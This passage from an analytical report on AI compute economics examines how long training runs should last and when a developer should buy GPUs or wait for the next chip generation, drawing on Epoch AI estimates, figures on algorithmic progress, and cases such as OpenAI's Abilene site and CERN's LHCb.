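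Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that GPU price-performance doubles every 2.46 years. This makes g equal to 0.281 a year and the best run length about 3.6 years.

The 1999 threshold of 26 months is also 1/g, the time in which chips become about 2.72 times as fast. If speed doubles every D months, g is ln 2 ÷ D, so 1/g is about 1.44 × D. That gives 26 months for a doubling time of 18 months and about 43 months for a doubling time of 2.46 years. The two calculations differ only in how quickly they assume chips improve.

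Finishing a fixed job as early as possible and getting the most compute by a fixed date have the same solution because they involve the same trade-off. If L months of running time remain, waiting one month gives up a fraction 1/L of that time and raises the speed by a fraction g. The loss and the gain balance when L equals 1/g.

The rates of improvement found earlier for AI chips give a wide range of critical lengths:

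| Measure of improvement | Rate | Critical length, 1/g |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, Epoch AI's older estimate | 1.35x a year | 40 months |
| Price-performance, Epoch AI's newer estimate | 1.49x a year | 30 months |
| FP8 per dollar, GB200 to Rubin | 1.8x in two years | 41 months |
| FP8 per gigawatt, Blackwell to Rubin | 2.5x in two years | 26 months |
| BF16 per gigawatt, Blackwell to Rubin | 1.15x in two years | 14 years |

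A gain of 2.5x in two years is almost exactly a doubling every 18 months, so a company that trains in FP8 and has limited power gets the same 26-month threshold as the researchers in 1999. If its target date is two years away and it waits six months, smooth improvement makes its chips 1.26 times as fast, but they run for 18 months instead of 24. The cluster does about 6% less computing, so the company should fill the building with chips now. A company that trains in BF16 should not wait, whichever realistic target date it has.

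Compute per dollar falls fairly little if a run is moderately shorter or longer than the best length. A run half as long as the best one achieves 82% of the maximum, and a run twice as long achieves 74%. A very short run does much worse. If price-performance grows 1.35x a year, buying chips for a single three-month run gives only about a fifth of the compute per dollar of a 40-month run. That comparison leaves out the value the chips still have after the run.

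### Growing budgets and better algorithms

No AI company trains one model for three years. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that much shorter runs make sense because chips are not the only thing that improves while a developer waits. Its budget may grow, and its training methods may improve. If the developer has to settle all of these when it starts, the growth rates add up:

**longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware + growth of budget + growth of algorithms)**

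The budget estimate starts from the finding that the compute used in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, a continuous growth rate of 1.31 a year. Subtracting 0.281 for hardware improvements leaves 1.03 for spending, or about 2.8x a year. Growth in hardware and budgets together limits a run to 9.1 months.

The estimate for algorithms comes from a 2020 study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a given result fell 44-fold over seven years, a continuous growth rate of 0.541, or about 1.7x a year. Improvements in hardware and algorithms together limit a run to 1.2 years, and all three factors limit it to 6.5 months.

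The limits that include budgets assume that a developer can't use new money once the run has begun. In practice, it can pause a run, save the state of the model and resume on a larger cluster. The total compute is then:

**compute = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + compute from chips added later**

Here, I(S) is the money available at the start. Chips added at a later date work from that date until the deadline.

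If the developer delays its start by a month, it has more money to spend on its first chips. But without the delay, it would have received the same money and spent it on the same chips a month into the run, so budget growth gives it no reason to wait. When Sevilla and colleagues solved this version, budget growth cancelled out and the best run length was again 1/g, where g is the rate of hardware improvement alone, or 3.6 years.

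Better algorithms complicate this result. The developer can add chips during a run, but the model assumes that it keeps the training method it chose at the start. In May 2026, Epoch AI added this case, which Sebastian DeLorenzo had developed. Let h, i and a be the growth rates of hardware, budgets and algorithms, and let k be h + i. The best length L then satisfies:

**h × L × (1 + a/k) + (a × i/k²) × (e^(k × L) − 1) = 1**

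The equation has no simple solution, but it is easy to solve numerically. With the 2022 growth rates, L is 0.85 years, or 10.2 months.

If the budget doesn't grow, i is zero and the equation gives the earlier limit of 1.2 years. A growing budget lowers this limit because most of the compute in a long run then comes from chips bought late, and those chips still use the method the run started with. Starting later lets that compute use a better method. The report's headline figure of 14 to 15 months corresponds to the case without budget growth.

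| What improves over time | Can the developer add chips during the run? | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Makes no difference | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budget | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware and budget | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | Makes no difference | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, budget and algorithms | No | 6.5 months |
| Hardware, budget and algorithms | Yes | 10.2 months |

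If the company's building uses all of its available power from the first day, the company can add compute to the run only by linking a second site or replacing chips that still work.

Sevilla and colleagues think most of these limits are too high. Developers can't be sure how fast anything will improve, which makes them reluctant to commit money to a long training run. Long runs are also hard to keep going. When Meta trained its OPT model on 128 servers, failures kept the training from running for more than a day or two at a time.

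The limits also assume that the developer buys its chips. A developer that rents a small part of a large cloud has an incentive to wait until just before the deadline and then rent many chips for a short time. The largest runs can't work this way, because no cloud has that much spare capacity.

### The 2025 update

In 2025, Epoch AI repeated the calculation with newer data. It used improvement rates of 3x a year for algorithms, with a range of 2x to 6x, and 1.35x a year for hardware. Together these rates limit a training run to 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

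Epoch AI also measured the training times of 38 large language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by compute at release. These times grew by about 1.4x a year (1.3x to 1.5x). At that rate, frontier runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If run lengths stop growing, training compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster, by building clusters more quickly or spreading each run over several clusters.

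The update leaves out budget growth because Epoch AI believes developers can now add chips during a run. Under the May 2026 equation, budget growth still matters in that case. With the 2025 rates for hardware and algorithms and the 2022 rate for budgets, the equation gives a limit on run length of about 6.6 months. On Epoch AI's trend, frontier runs would have reached that length around August 2026, nine months earlier than in the update.

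In both calculations, algorithmic progress is the main reason to keep training runs short. Algorithmic gains of 3x a year equal a continuous growth rate of 1.10, compared with 0.30 for chip gains of 1.35x a year. Without algorithmic progress, the limit on run length would be 40 months instead of 8.6.

Each later run in the building can use the latest training method, even though the chips stay the same. Algorithmic progress is therefore a reason to keep each run short, but it gives the company little reason to leave the building empty. To decide when to fill the building, the company should use the lengths based on hardware progress alone, which are about two to three and a half years in FP8.

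### How fast training methods improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely that the best length of a run could be three months or nearly two years. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho collects the main estimates and explains how researchers made them. Some choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and measure how fast that compute falls over time. Others fit a statistical model to compute, performance and release dates. Both approaches rely on small samples and on guesses about how much compute companies used.

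The 3x figure comes from a 2024 study that Ho co-wrote. The study covers pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Ho gives the figure's 95% confidence interval as 1.5x to 64x. His best guess for all training, including later phases such as reinforcement learning, is about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2x and 50x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives even higher figures, 16x to 60x a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. These figures measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A developer can often match an older model with little compute through distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one. As Ho points out, distillation doesn't let a developer exceed the best existing models with the same compute, so the catch-up rate is probably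 too high for a frontier company to use in deciding when to start.

Ho also has doubts about his own estimate. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and at 10x a year its training should have been about a million times as efficient. The designs of the two models don't differ enough to explain a gain that large. He thinks much of it comes from better training data, and some of the rest from methods that help more as training runs get larger.

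In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM in training runs of different sizes. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times at 3e16. Extending the trend to 1e23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000x, or about 2.2x a year.

Most of the gain came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. Most of the other innovations tested had effects that didn't grow with scale. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the work by MIT FutureTech, puts their combined gain at less than 10x.

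A gain that grows with the size of the run gives a developer no reason to wait. A company that starts today already uses a Transformer and the corrected balance. Both will help it more if its next run is ten times larger, but that benefit comes from the extra compute. An estimate based on release dates would still count this benefit as algorithmic progress, and the formula for the longest run would include it as a gain from starting later.

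But the evidence for this explanation is thin. The experiments used at most 1e18 FLOP, so the results for 1e23 FLOP are extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress has favoured large runs but offers another possible reason. Researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because companies were scaling up. If so, they might have found other methods had compute stayed flat. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as only weak evidence that past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones.

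A February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a much lower figure by sorting improvements into types. It estimates that changes to the core training algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the 2022 correction, add up to less than 10x, or about 30% a year. The author wrote it quickly and says he is not an expert, but he checks the estimate against a real case. Nanochat, a recent small model, matches GPT-2 and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He divides this 600-fold saving into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from algorithms, 2.5x from tuning the software to the chips and 8x from better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100x in seven years, or 1.9x a year.

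The same post warns against counting a gain twice. When a new chip supports a shorter number format, engineers have to adapt the training method to use it. A company might call the resulting saving algorithmic progress, although the chip's higher rated speed already includes it. Adding the growth rates for chips and algorithms would then make waiting look better than it is.

The forum participant who thinks most efficiency gains fade as models grow concludes that they mostly don't compound. A farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after doesn't end up with a thousand times as much fruit. Similarly, better filtering of training text may stop helping once larger models need more text than the filters let through. As evidence that little compounds, he cites an experiment in which six years of improvements to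 the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of five, or about 1.3x a year. However, the experiment left out mixture-of-experts models.

Another participant replied that the best-known improvements have kept working at larger scales. He cited Epoch AI comparisons in which efficiency rose about 4x a year, at least over short periods, and thought this showed that gains could compound for about three years.

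The objection matters more for long forecasts of effective compute than for the timing of a single run. A method that will be obsolete in 2029 can still make it worthwhile to start a run a few months later in 2027. For that choice, the relevant rate is how much better the best available method will be after a few months, on a run of the planned size. None of the published estimates measures exactly this. With hardware improving 1.35x a year, they give these limits:

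| Yearly gain from algorithms | What the figure covers | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hardware only | 40 months |
| 1.3x | Changes to the core training algorithm | 21 months |
| 1.9x | The nanochat comparison, including data | 13 months |
| 2.2x | Transformer over LSTM, extrapolated to large runs | 11 months |
| 3x | Epoch AI's input in 2025 | 8.6 months |
| 10x | Ho's guess for all training | 4.6 months |
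| 16x to 60x | Matching existing models | 3 to 4 months |

Gains from scale and distillation aren't a reason to wait, so the true limit for a frontier run is probably longer than the estimates of 10x and above imply. Better data does favor waiting, because a developer that starts later can train on all the data it has collected in the meantime. But a developer can also add some of that data partway through a run, so this gain doesn't always require a later start.

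### What past training runs show

If developers planned their runs this way, they would use recent chips, and longer runs would tend to use older chips than shorter runs. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, which a student wrote in a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI, tests both predictions. The student started with 746 training runs but could use only 95, mainly because many had no recorded length.

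The longest run, from 2019, lasted six months. It exceeded only the shortest of Epoch AI's limits, which was 5.4 months and used the estimate of algorithmic progress current at the time.

The predictions about chips were wrong. On average, training runs used GPUs that had come out 2.54 years earlier and had roughly half the price-performance of the best chips available. Runs with bigger budgets didn't use newer chips. Among runs of more than 1e20 FLOP, the GPUs were three years old on average.

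The student also found no relationship between the length of a run and the price-performance of its chips in the data as a whole or within any single year except 2016, which had only four runs. One likely reason is that most runs are shorter than the gap between chip generations, so a slightly later start would not have brought better chips.

The student also asked AI researchers how they planned their runs. Many didn't answer or said they couldn't discuss it, but members of EleutherAI, an open-source research group, said that hardware and software progress were too hard to predict to plan around. They also claimed that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training run by changing hardware partway through. The student was over 95% confident that Epoch AI's model fails to describe past decisions.

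The age of the chips is not strong evidence against the model, because a company that bought the best GPUs available and used them for three years would appear in the data with old chips even if it had timed the purchase perfectly. A proper test would need the date when each cluster was bought or rented, but the data include only the date of the run and the year the chip came out. The missing trade-off between run length and chip quality is stronger evidence against the model, and so are the researchers' own accounts of how they plan.

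Sevilla and colleagues anticipated the objection that developers don't optimise for a deadline, and argue that competition can make the limit hold anyway. Many companies start runs at different times, and in any quarter the largest new model should come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. Companies that train for much longer or shorter fall behind, whatever their reasons for doing so.

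This kind of competition is weak when runs are near the best length. A run twice the best length gets 26% less effective compute for the same money. A company could make up for that by spending about 36% more, and AI companies' budgets can easily differ by more than that. At four times the best length, the loss is about 80%, so competition is more likely to rule out runs of three years than runs of 15 months.

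In a later forum comment, Epoch AI gave a more practical reason for short runs, which is that developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. It still expected runs to stay under about a year while hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. Large runs at the time, such as Meta's Llama 3, took up to 90 days, so they would have been within that limit even if nobody had considered waiting for better chips.

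## When it pays to wait if chips improve in steps

Chip speed rises in steps, with each new generation. If the company with the empty building waits six months, the fastest chips on sale will be either the same as today's or a new generation that might be 2.5 times as fast. With smooth improvement, they would be 1.26 times as fast. The value of waiting therefore depends on how soon the next generation arrives.

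The gaps between NVIDIA's flagship training chips have ranged from one to three years. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) dates the chips to 2016, 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2024.

Economists have long studied when a firm should adopt a technology that will soon improve. Many of their models treat breakthroughs as memoryless, meaning that the time since the last one doesn't help predict the next, as *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (2021) points out. Chip buyers have more information, because chipmakers' roadmaps give them an expected date for the next generation.

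### The break-even horizon

Suppose the next generation is w months away and r times as fast, and the target date is D months away. If one unit of work is what a cluster of today's chips does in a month, the two options give:

**start now: D units**

**wait: r × (D − w) units**

The two are equal when D = r × (D − w). Solving for D gives the break-even horizon:

**break-even horizon = w × r ÷ (r − 1)**

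If the target date is further away than this, waiting yields more total compute. If it is closer, the company should start now.

With a six-month wait and r = 2.5, the cluster that starts now is 6 units ahead when the later one starts. The later cluster then does 2.5 units a month against the first cluster's 1, so it gains 1.5 units a month and catches up after four months. This is 10 months from today, which matches the formula.

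Most values of r in the table below come from the earlier comparison of Blackwell and Rubin. The value of 1.9, for the step from Hopper to Blackwell, comes from *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), which compares H100 and GB200 clusters on the same power budget. Each GB200 did 2.4 times the work of an H100, but fewer fit within the budget, so the cluster did 1.9 times as much. The GB200s ran at 80% of their maximum power. At full power, the cluster's gain would have been about 1.7x, still more than the 1.5x expected from rated speeds.

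| r | Example | w = 3 months | w = 6 | w = 12 | w = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | BF16 per gigawatt, Blackwell to Rubin | 23 | 46 | 92 | 184 |
| 1.6 | BF16 per GPU, Blackwell to Rubin | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 1.8 | FP8 per dollar, GB200 to Rubin | 7 | 14 | 27 | 54 |
| 1.9 | Same power, H100 to GB200 | 6 | 13 | 25 | 51 |
| 2 | | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 2.5 | FP8 per gigawatt, Blackwell to Rubin | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
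| 3.5 | FP8 per GPU, Blackwell to Rubin | 4 | 8 | 17 | 34 |

The horizons, in months from today, grow in proportion to the wait and are most sensitive to r when r is close to 1. The number of dies that fit in a gigawatt is uncertain, so the FP8 gain could be anywhere from 2.2x to 2.8x. For a six-month wait, that range moves the horizon only from 11 months to a little over 9. The same uncertainty puts the BF16 gain between nothing and 1.3x, so a six-month wait would take at least 26 months to pay off and might never do so. A company that trains in FP8 can decide with rough figures, but one that trains in BF16 would need a precise value of r and probably shouldn't wait without one.

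The same threshold determines which option finishes a fixed job first, because the later cluster catches up with the earlier one in total work only once. A job that takes J months on today's chips finishes after w + J/r months if the company waits. The two options finish together when J = w × r ÷ (r − 1). With a six-month wait and r = 2.5, an 8-month job finishes after 9.2 months, so waiting delays it by 1.2 months. A 15-month job finishes after 12 months, three months sooner than on today's chips.

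If chips improve in steps, waiting can yield more compute even when the smooth calculation favors starting now. With a target date two years away and smooth progress of 2.5x every two years, waiting six months leaves the company with about 6% less compute. If the whole 2.5x improvement instead arrives in six months, starting now yields 24 units of compute and waiting yields 45.

Stepwise improvement can also make waiting look worse. When a new generation comes out, the next one is two years away, and at r = 2.5 the break-even horizon is 40 months, compared with 26 months under smooth improvement. The horizon shrinks as the next release approaches, and it drops below 26 months about eight months into the cycle. From then on, assuming smooth improvement understates the case for waiting.

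### Delays within and across generations

The same formula applies whether a company chooses to wait for better chips or has to wait for a permit, a construction crew or a power connection. The table shows how much work a cluster does in 24 months if the next generation arrives in month 6 and r is 2.5.

| Delay | Chips | Months of operation | Units of work by month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Current | 24 | 24 |
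| 3 months | Current | 21 | 21 |
| 5 months | Current | 19 | 19 |
| 6 months | Next | 18 | 45 |
| 9 months | Next | 15 | 37.5 |
| 12 months | Next | 12 | 30 |
| 15 months | Next | 9 | 22.5 |

A five-month delay loses the company a fifth of its compute, because it still gets the same chips. With a six-month delay it gets faster chips, and its total compute is more than double what it would be with a five-month delay. Each further month of delay loses 2.5 units of compute because the new cluster is faster, but the company still gets more compute than under the original plan if the delay is shorter than 14.4 months.

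Most short delays begin and end within the same chip generation. If releases are two years apart and a site's opening date is unrelated to them, a six-month delay has only a one in four chance of including a release.

Waiting past the release of a new chip generation helps only if the company can still change its order. If it has already paid for the old chips, it gets those chips late. Its building may also not suit the new chips, which can need more power and cooling per rack.

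A new chip release isn't always a step up in performance. A company that trains in FP8 or BF16 only loses time by waiting for the GB300 instead of using the GB200. In FP4, where r is 1.5, a 12-month delay would break even after 36 months.

In the formula, w is the extra time that waiting for new chips adds. If the building won't have power for a year and new chips will be on sale by then, w is zero, and the new chips are the better choice for any target date as long as r is above 1.

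OpenAI seems to have been in this position in Abilene, Texas. Oracle had leased eight buildings there for OpenAI, with room for about 400,000 Blackwell chips, and wanted it to take six more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*, the companies dropped the expansion because the additional power wouldn't be available for at least a year, and OpenAI planned to buy Rubin chips for a different site instead.

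The evidence that chip timing drove the decision is thin. It comes from one unnamed person in a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Walking Away From Expanding Its Stargate Data Center With Oracle*. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributes the decision to drawn-out negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Oracle called reports about Abilene "false and incorrect", but Tom's Hardware (2026) noted that Oracle's statement didn't address whether it had dropped the expansion lease.

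Chip timing only partly explains OpenAI's decision. It is a good reason not to order Blackwell chips for a building that will open when Rubin chips are available. But OpenAI could presumably have put Rubin chips in the Abilene expansion once the power arrived, so it must have had some other reason to prefer a different site. Meanwhile, Meta was considering leasing the expansion site.

A longer delay is more likely to span the release of a better chip, but it takes longer to make up. Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt campus planned for Oracle and OpenAI, may open one or two years late because of problems with the gas supply for its fuel cells, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), which cites SemiAnalysis. If the campus opened a year late with chips that did 2.5 times as much computing per gigawatt, its total compute would catch up with the original plan 20 months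 after the original opening date. If it opened two years late with those chips, catching up would take 40 months from that date. With the originally planned chips, it would never catch up.

While a company waits, the next chip can also be delayed or offer a smaller gain than expected. Kyber, the new rack for Rubin Ultra, is reportedly late, and SemiAnalysis has reported that NVIDIA also cancelled the larger version of the chip. The remaining version has about half the real-world performance, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that NVIDIA denies the delay. Suppose a buyer had expected a 3x gain after 12 months, which gives a break-even horizon of 18 months. If the gain halved to 1.5x and the wait doubled to 24 months, the horizon would rise to 72 months.

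### One training run or a whole cluster

Turned around, the formula gives the longest wait that pays off for a given target date:

**longest worthwhile wait = D × (1 − 1/r)**

| Target date | r = 1.15 | r = 1.8 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.4 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 1.6 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| 24 months | 3.1 | 10.7 | 14.4 |
| 48 months | 6.3 | 21.3 | 28.8 |

A developer that has working chips and wants to finish one three-month training run as soon as possible should wait for chips that are 2.5 times as fast only if they will arrive within 1.8 months. The run would take 1.2 months on the new chips, so after a longer wait it would finish later than on the old ones. Chip generations are one to three years apart, so a developer will rarely be that close to a release.

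A cluster is used for many training runs over several years, so buyers choose a chip generation when they buy the cluster, not before each run. At that point, waiting six months or a year for better chips can be worthwhile.

Waiting makes sense for nearer deadlines if the company wants the largest single run it can finish in time and no run lasts more than three months. A run started now is then limited to 3 units, however far away the deadline is. New chips that arrive in six months can match that in 1.2 months, so waiting allows a larger run if the deadline is more than 7.2 months away, rather than 10. If the deadline is at least nine months away, the run can be 2.5 times as large.

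If the target date is far enough away, even a buyer on release day should wait for the next generation. With a target date four years away and r = 2.5, the longest worthwhile wait is almost 29 months, which is more than the two years between generations. Two years on the new chips would yield 60 units, compared with 48 from four years on the current ones. A company that kept moving its target date to stay four years ahead would keep postponing its purchase and never train anything.

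A fixed target date avoids this trap because the date gets closer as the company waits. After two years, the date is only two years away and the company should buy. But a real developer also needs models before that date, and the formula doesn't count the value of having them early.

The formula also assumes that the company fills the building only once. If it can afford two sets of chips, it can install today's now and replace them when the next generation arrives:

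**start now and replace: w + r × (D − w) units**

Buying now and replacing the chips when the next generation arrives yields w more units than waiting, ignoring the downtime for the swap. In the two-year example, it yields 51 units instead of 45. Waiting makes sense only if the company can't replace the chips so soon, or if the six extra units aren't worth the price of chips it will use for six months and then sell or move elsewhere.

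### How much steps change the best run length

Sevilla and colleagues assumed smooth progress when they calculated the longest worthwhile training run. They acknowledged in a footnote that hardware improves in jumps, but expected their main conclusions to hold, with the best length occasionally shifting by "a few months". They didn't publish a calculation for this, but their method can be used to check it.

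If hardware alone improves, at 1.35x a year, and a new generation arrives every two years, each generation is a 1.82x gain over the last. A developer with a distant deadline should start on a release day, because starting between releases gives it the same chips for less time. Waiting two years for the next generation breaks even when 53 months remain before the deadline. If more time than that remains at a release, the developer should wait for the next one, which leaves at least 29 months. The best run therefore lasts between 29 and 53 months, depending on where the deadline falls in the release cycle, compared with 40 months under smooth progress.

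The difference is smaller if algorithms also improve, at a smooth 3x a year, while chips still improve in steps. Between releases, algorithmic progress is then the developer's only reason to delay, and the best run lasts 10.9 months. A shorter run is better only if a new generation arrives between about 3 and 11 months before the deadline, and the developer should then start on the release day. If the chips arrive later, too little time remains to use them.

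If chips improve in steps, the limit on run length rises from 8.6 months to 10.9, which fits the footnote. With the slower algorithmic progress in the original 2022 report, the limit rises by more, from 14.6 months to 22. The claim is reasonably accurate for the run lengths that Sevilla and colleagues set out to estimate, at least with recent rates of progress. It doesn't apply to buying a cluster, where a release six months away can determine whether a company with a two-year target should buy or wait.

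### Splitting a purchase between generations

A cautious company might spend half its budget on today's chips and half on the next generation. In this model, that is never better than choosing one of them. If the company spends a share x of a fixed budget now and the rest later, its total is:

**x × D + (1 − x) × r × (D − w)**

Every dollar moved from the worse option to the better one adds the same amount of compute, so the company should spend its whole budget on the better option. Suppose the next generation is six months away and gives 1.8 times as much compute per dollar. By month 24, buying now yields 24 units of compute, waiting yields 32.4 and an even split yields 28.2. By month 12, the figures are 12, 10.8 and 11.4. The split comes second both times. All the options give the same total only at the break-even horizon of 13.5 months.

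Sevilla and colleagues likewise concluded that, if chips improve smoothly, a developer with a fixed budget should spend all of it when a dollar buys the most compute before the deadline.

Companies split their purchases anyway, often because the money or buildings become available gradually. At its Arizona site for OpenAI, Microsoft completed a building of H100s in 2023, one of H200s in 2024 and two of GB200s in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. A company whose budget grows each year can end up with a mixture of chips by buying the best available each time, without dividing a fixed sum.

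A company may also have more than one target date. With a six-month wait and r = 2.5, buying now yields 8 units by month 8 and 24 by month 24, while waiting yields 5 and 45. If the company needs at least 6 units by month 8 to keep up with a competitor, it can't spend its whole budget on the new chips. Splitting the budget evenly between current and new chips yields 6.5 units by month 8 and 34.5 by month 24. A company that would rather avoid the worst outcome than maximize the average also has reason to split its budget if it is unsure when the next generation will arrive.

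Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reasoned similarly on the Dwarkesh Podcast when his hosts asked why the company had given up sites that competitors then took. One host, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, had lowered his forecast of Microsoft's capacity in 2028 from 12 or 13 gigawatts to about 9.5. Nadella said he hadn't wanted Microsoft to be writing off the cost of a single generation of chips for four or five years. NVIDIA had sped up its releases, and a data center for Rubin chips would need very different power and cooling from one for the GB200. He preferred to spread construction over 2027 and 2028.

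That is a sensible reason to avoid filling many buildings with one generation, but it doesn't show that Microsoft would have had less compute if it had kept the sites. Nadella was defending a decision that had let Oracle catch up, and he also gave reasons unrelated to chips, such as not wanting to depend on a single customer and needing data centers in more countries.

The LHCb physics experiment at CERN, near Geneva, provides a clearer case. It records up to 30 million particle-beam crossings a second and uses GPUs to decide immediately which to keep. *A Comparison of CPU and GPU implementations for the LHCb Experiment* (Aaij, Adinolfi and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to buy only half of the processing capacity for 2022. Physicists would be testing the upgraded detector that year, so they expected fewer collisions and half the processing load.

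The physicists planned to put one GPU in each of about 173 servers and leave the remaining slots for the next generation, which they expected within two years. Slots were scarce, so filling them all at once would have left no room for faster cards. GPUs made up only about 5% of the system's estimated cost, so the plan postponed less than 3% of the spending.

LHCb had already gained a chip generation during its preparations. *Evolution of the energy efficiency of LHCb's real-time processing* (2021) uses the GeForce 2080 Ti, from NVIDIA's 2018 Turing generation, as its reference and puts the requirement at about 200 cards. According to *The LHCb upgrade I* (2023), LHCb was using the RTX A5000 by the first data-taking run. That card is from the next generation, Ampere.

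Splitting the purchase worked for LHCb because the second half of the GPUs would have had nothing to do in the first year. LHCb lost no useful work by postponing them, so w was effectively zero for that half. It couldn't postpone the first half, because any collisions it failed to process would have been lost. The same physicists were less keen to split the purchase of disk storage, because installing it in two stages would have required a lot of extra mechanical work and cabling.

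An AI developer can usually find a use for every chip it can power, so it can seldom delay part of a chip purchase without losing useful compute. It comes closest when part of a site doesn't have electricity yet.

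## What the months of waiting cost

The break-even horizon counts an operation in the first month the same as one in the last, and it assigns the chips no value after the target date. But a company that fills its building now can use the chips to serve users and run experiments while it waits for the next generation, then keep them, sell them or rent them out. The case for buying early therefore also depends on how much a few months of computing are worth and how quickly chips lose value.

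### Using the chips in the meantime

Over its life, a cluster is used mostly for work other than its largest training run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the hardware used for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, and that the final run used up only about $40 million in hardware value and electricity, or 5% of that. The owner had to recover the rest of the purchase price through other work.

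Some of that work has to come before the run. Developers test methods on smaller models, and some large runs fail. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2. They based this on evidence about GPT-3, OPT, BLOOM and Meta's computing infrastructure.

Suppose the company has no other cluster and waits six months for chips that are 2.5 times as fast. A three-month training run on them takes 7.5 units of compute, where a unit is a month's work on today's chips. At the median ratio, the company also needs 9 units for experiments and other development work. If it does all of that work before the training run, the work takes 3.6 months on the new chips. If the company had installed today's chips first and replaced them after six months, it would already have done 6 of the 9 units, and the remaining 3 would take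 1.2 months. A company that can run its experiments on other clusters loses much less by waiting.

The break-even formula can include the extra value of early compute. Let p be the value of a unit done during the waiting months, relative to a unit done later. Starting now is then worth p × w + (D − w), where w is the wait and D the time to the target date, and waiting is worth r × (D − w). The two are equal at:

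**weighted break-even horizon = w × (1 + p ÷ (r − 1))**

If p is 1, this is the earlier formula. For a six-month wait, other values of p give these horizons, in months:

| Value of early compute, p | r = 1.8 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 13.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 21 | 14 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 18 |

With a target date two years away and r = 2.5, the company should start now only if early compute is worth at least 4.5 times as much as later compute. At r = 1.8, the threshold falls to 2.4 times. This ratio, p, rises above 1 when early compute is used for experiments that improve every later run. It can fall below 1 for a company that sells its compute if the market price is rising.

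### How fast chips lose value

Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value as fast as new chips improve, since a buyer shouldn't pay more for an old chip than for the same speed in a new one. Their rate is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.38x:

**value = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × years)**

A chip keeps 72% of its value after one year and 52% after two. The study notes that these figures rest on the assumption that hardware improves continuously. If progress comes in steps, a chip should hold its value until a better one is on sale and then lose a lot of it at once. For a chip bought on release day, the table compares this stepped pattern with the smooth formula and with straight-line depreciation over six years, a common accounting method.

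| Age | Straight line over six years | Smooth progress, 1.38x a year | Steps of 1.8x every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 83% | 72% | 100% |
| 2 years | 67% | 52% | 56% |
| 3 years | 50% | 38% | 56% |
| 4 years | 33% | 28% | 31% |
| 6 years | 0% | 14% | 17% |

Real buyers see a release coming, so the drop should be less sudden. Still, a company that buys six months before a release could lose 44% of the price in those months, compared with 15% under the smooth formula.

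These percentages can be used to estimate the cost of buying chips now and replacing them later. Epoch AI's price-performance figures imply that a GB200 GPU costs about $37,000. Spread over the 4,380 hours in six months, a 44% loss comes to about $3.75 an hour and a 15% loss to about $1.25. Electricity and the work of swapping the chips are extra. If an hour of computing in the meantime is worth more to the company than the total hourly cost, it should fill the building now and replace the chips when the new ones arrive, provided it can pay for both sets and the building suits both.

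Actual prices have fallen more slowly than the formula predicts. In the 2024 study's data, an A100, the chip before the H100, was priced at $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, so it kept 83% of its price over two years. Epoch AI's prices show that the H100 kept 87% from 2023 to 2025. These may be prices for new chips, and used ones would sell for less.

Cottier and colleagues also tested how the gap between buying chips and starting a run affects the estimated cost of training. In their main estimate, they assumed that buyers received a GPU 90 days after it came on the market. When they lengthened the gap by removing that delay and moving the start of training 15 days later, estimated costs fell by 4% on average. When they shortened it with a 180-day delivery delay and a start 60 days earlier, costs rose by 10%. Costs grew by 2.4x a year in both cases, as in the main estimate.

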